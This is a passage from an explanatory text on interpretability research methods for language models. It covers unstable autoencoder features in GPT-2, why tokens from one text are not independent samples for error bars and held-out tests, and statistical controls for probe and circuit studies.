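Autoencoder features that differ between training runs can still describe the same part of the activations. Suppose one autoencoder finds three features along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and another finds features in the directions (2, 2, −1), (−1, 2, 2) and (2, −1, 2). The cosine between a feature from one set and a feature from the other is never above 0.67, so none of them match at the usual cutoff of 0.7, although both sets span the same space.

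Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this pattern in 96 autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. About 52% of the features recurred in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% recurred in 5% or fewer. The unstable features occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the main directions they occupied in one autoencoder closely matched those in the others.

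The unstable features still spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions. Random directions would also lie largely within a subspace that large, so a match is less striking than it would be for a plane or a line. An artificial dataset gives clearer evidence that the explanation can work. It contained 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. The 80 recurred almost every time, and the 20 only about a quarter of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that this does not prove every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

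The unstable features also mattered less to GPT-2's predictions. Removing them changed the predictions only slightly, while removing a quarter as many stable features did much more damage. A researcher explaining the model's behaviour could therefore start with the stable features and treat the unstable ones as a group.

### Tokens from one text are not independent trials

A language model produces an activation for every token, so 100 reviews of 200 tokens each give 20,000 activations. A researcher might treat these as 20,000 trials, but tokens in one review have the same author, film and tone, and attention carries information between them. The formula for averaging neurons with shared noise applies here too. If the activations of a unit at any two tokens in the same review correlate at 0.1, the average over one review has a variance of

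0.1 + 0.9/200 = 0.1045,

as a fraction of the variance for a single token. Averaging over 100 independent reviews divides this by 100, which gives the same precision as about 957 independent tokens. An error bar calculated from 20,000 tokens would be too small by a factor of about 4.6. Longer reviews would hardly help, because even unlimited tokens from 100 reviews would be worth only 1,000 independent ones.

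Tests on held-out data can fail for the same reason. If a researcher divides tokens at random between training and testing, nearly every review has tokens in both sets. A probe can then learn to recognise individual reviews and their labels without learning anything about sentiment. It would score well on the held-out tokens but fail on new reviews.

Activations can also drift over a text, as neural signals drift over a recording session. Some units track a token's position, so they will correlate with any label that tends to change from the start of a text to the end. Pairing the activations from one text with the labels from another of the same length keeps both trends but removes any real connection between the activations and the labels.

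Researchers should therefore split, resample and shuffle whole texts, not tokens. Prompts made from the same template are also related, so a fair test should hold out entire templates.

### Checks for a probe or a circuit

In a probe study, the researcher should choose the layer and any other settings on one set of texts, then measure accuracy on another. The researcher should then repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, on random networks, both with and without the trained word vectors. If each of BERT's 12 layers is tested separately, a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. The smallest possible p-value with 100 random networks is 0.0099, and meeting the corrected threshold takes at least 239 networks. Comparing the trained model's best layer with each random network's best layer is a single test, so 20 random networks are enough.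 If the probe passes, the model's training has made the property easier to decode, but the researcher still needs an intervention to show that the model uses it.

In a circuit study, the researcher should repeat the search on resampled prompts and with other reasonable settings, then report how often each connection recurs and how well each circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. Random circuits of the same size provide a baseline. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared each circuit with 100 random ones, and every circuit did better than all of them. The evaluation should keep only the connections that the search selected. Some studies keep every outgoing connection of the selected components, and in that paper doing so raised the accuracy of the connections common to all datasets by 22 to 85 percentage points. A researcher who compares two circuits by exchanging them should also try the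 comparison on a model known to have two mechanisms.

Writing down predictions before running the controls makes it harder to explain away an awkward result. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which examines where language models plan rhymes, recorded predictions for its random controls in advance. The researchers predicted that a model with random weights would show no jump in the probability of the rhyming word, and confirmed this with three sets of random weights and three sets of shuffled ones. They also predicted that activating random features would multiply the word's probability by no more than a set factor. That limit turned out to make no sense for common words, so they replaced it with a limit on the probability itself and disclosed the change.
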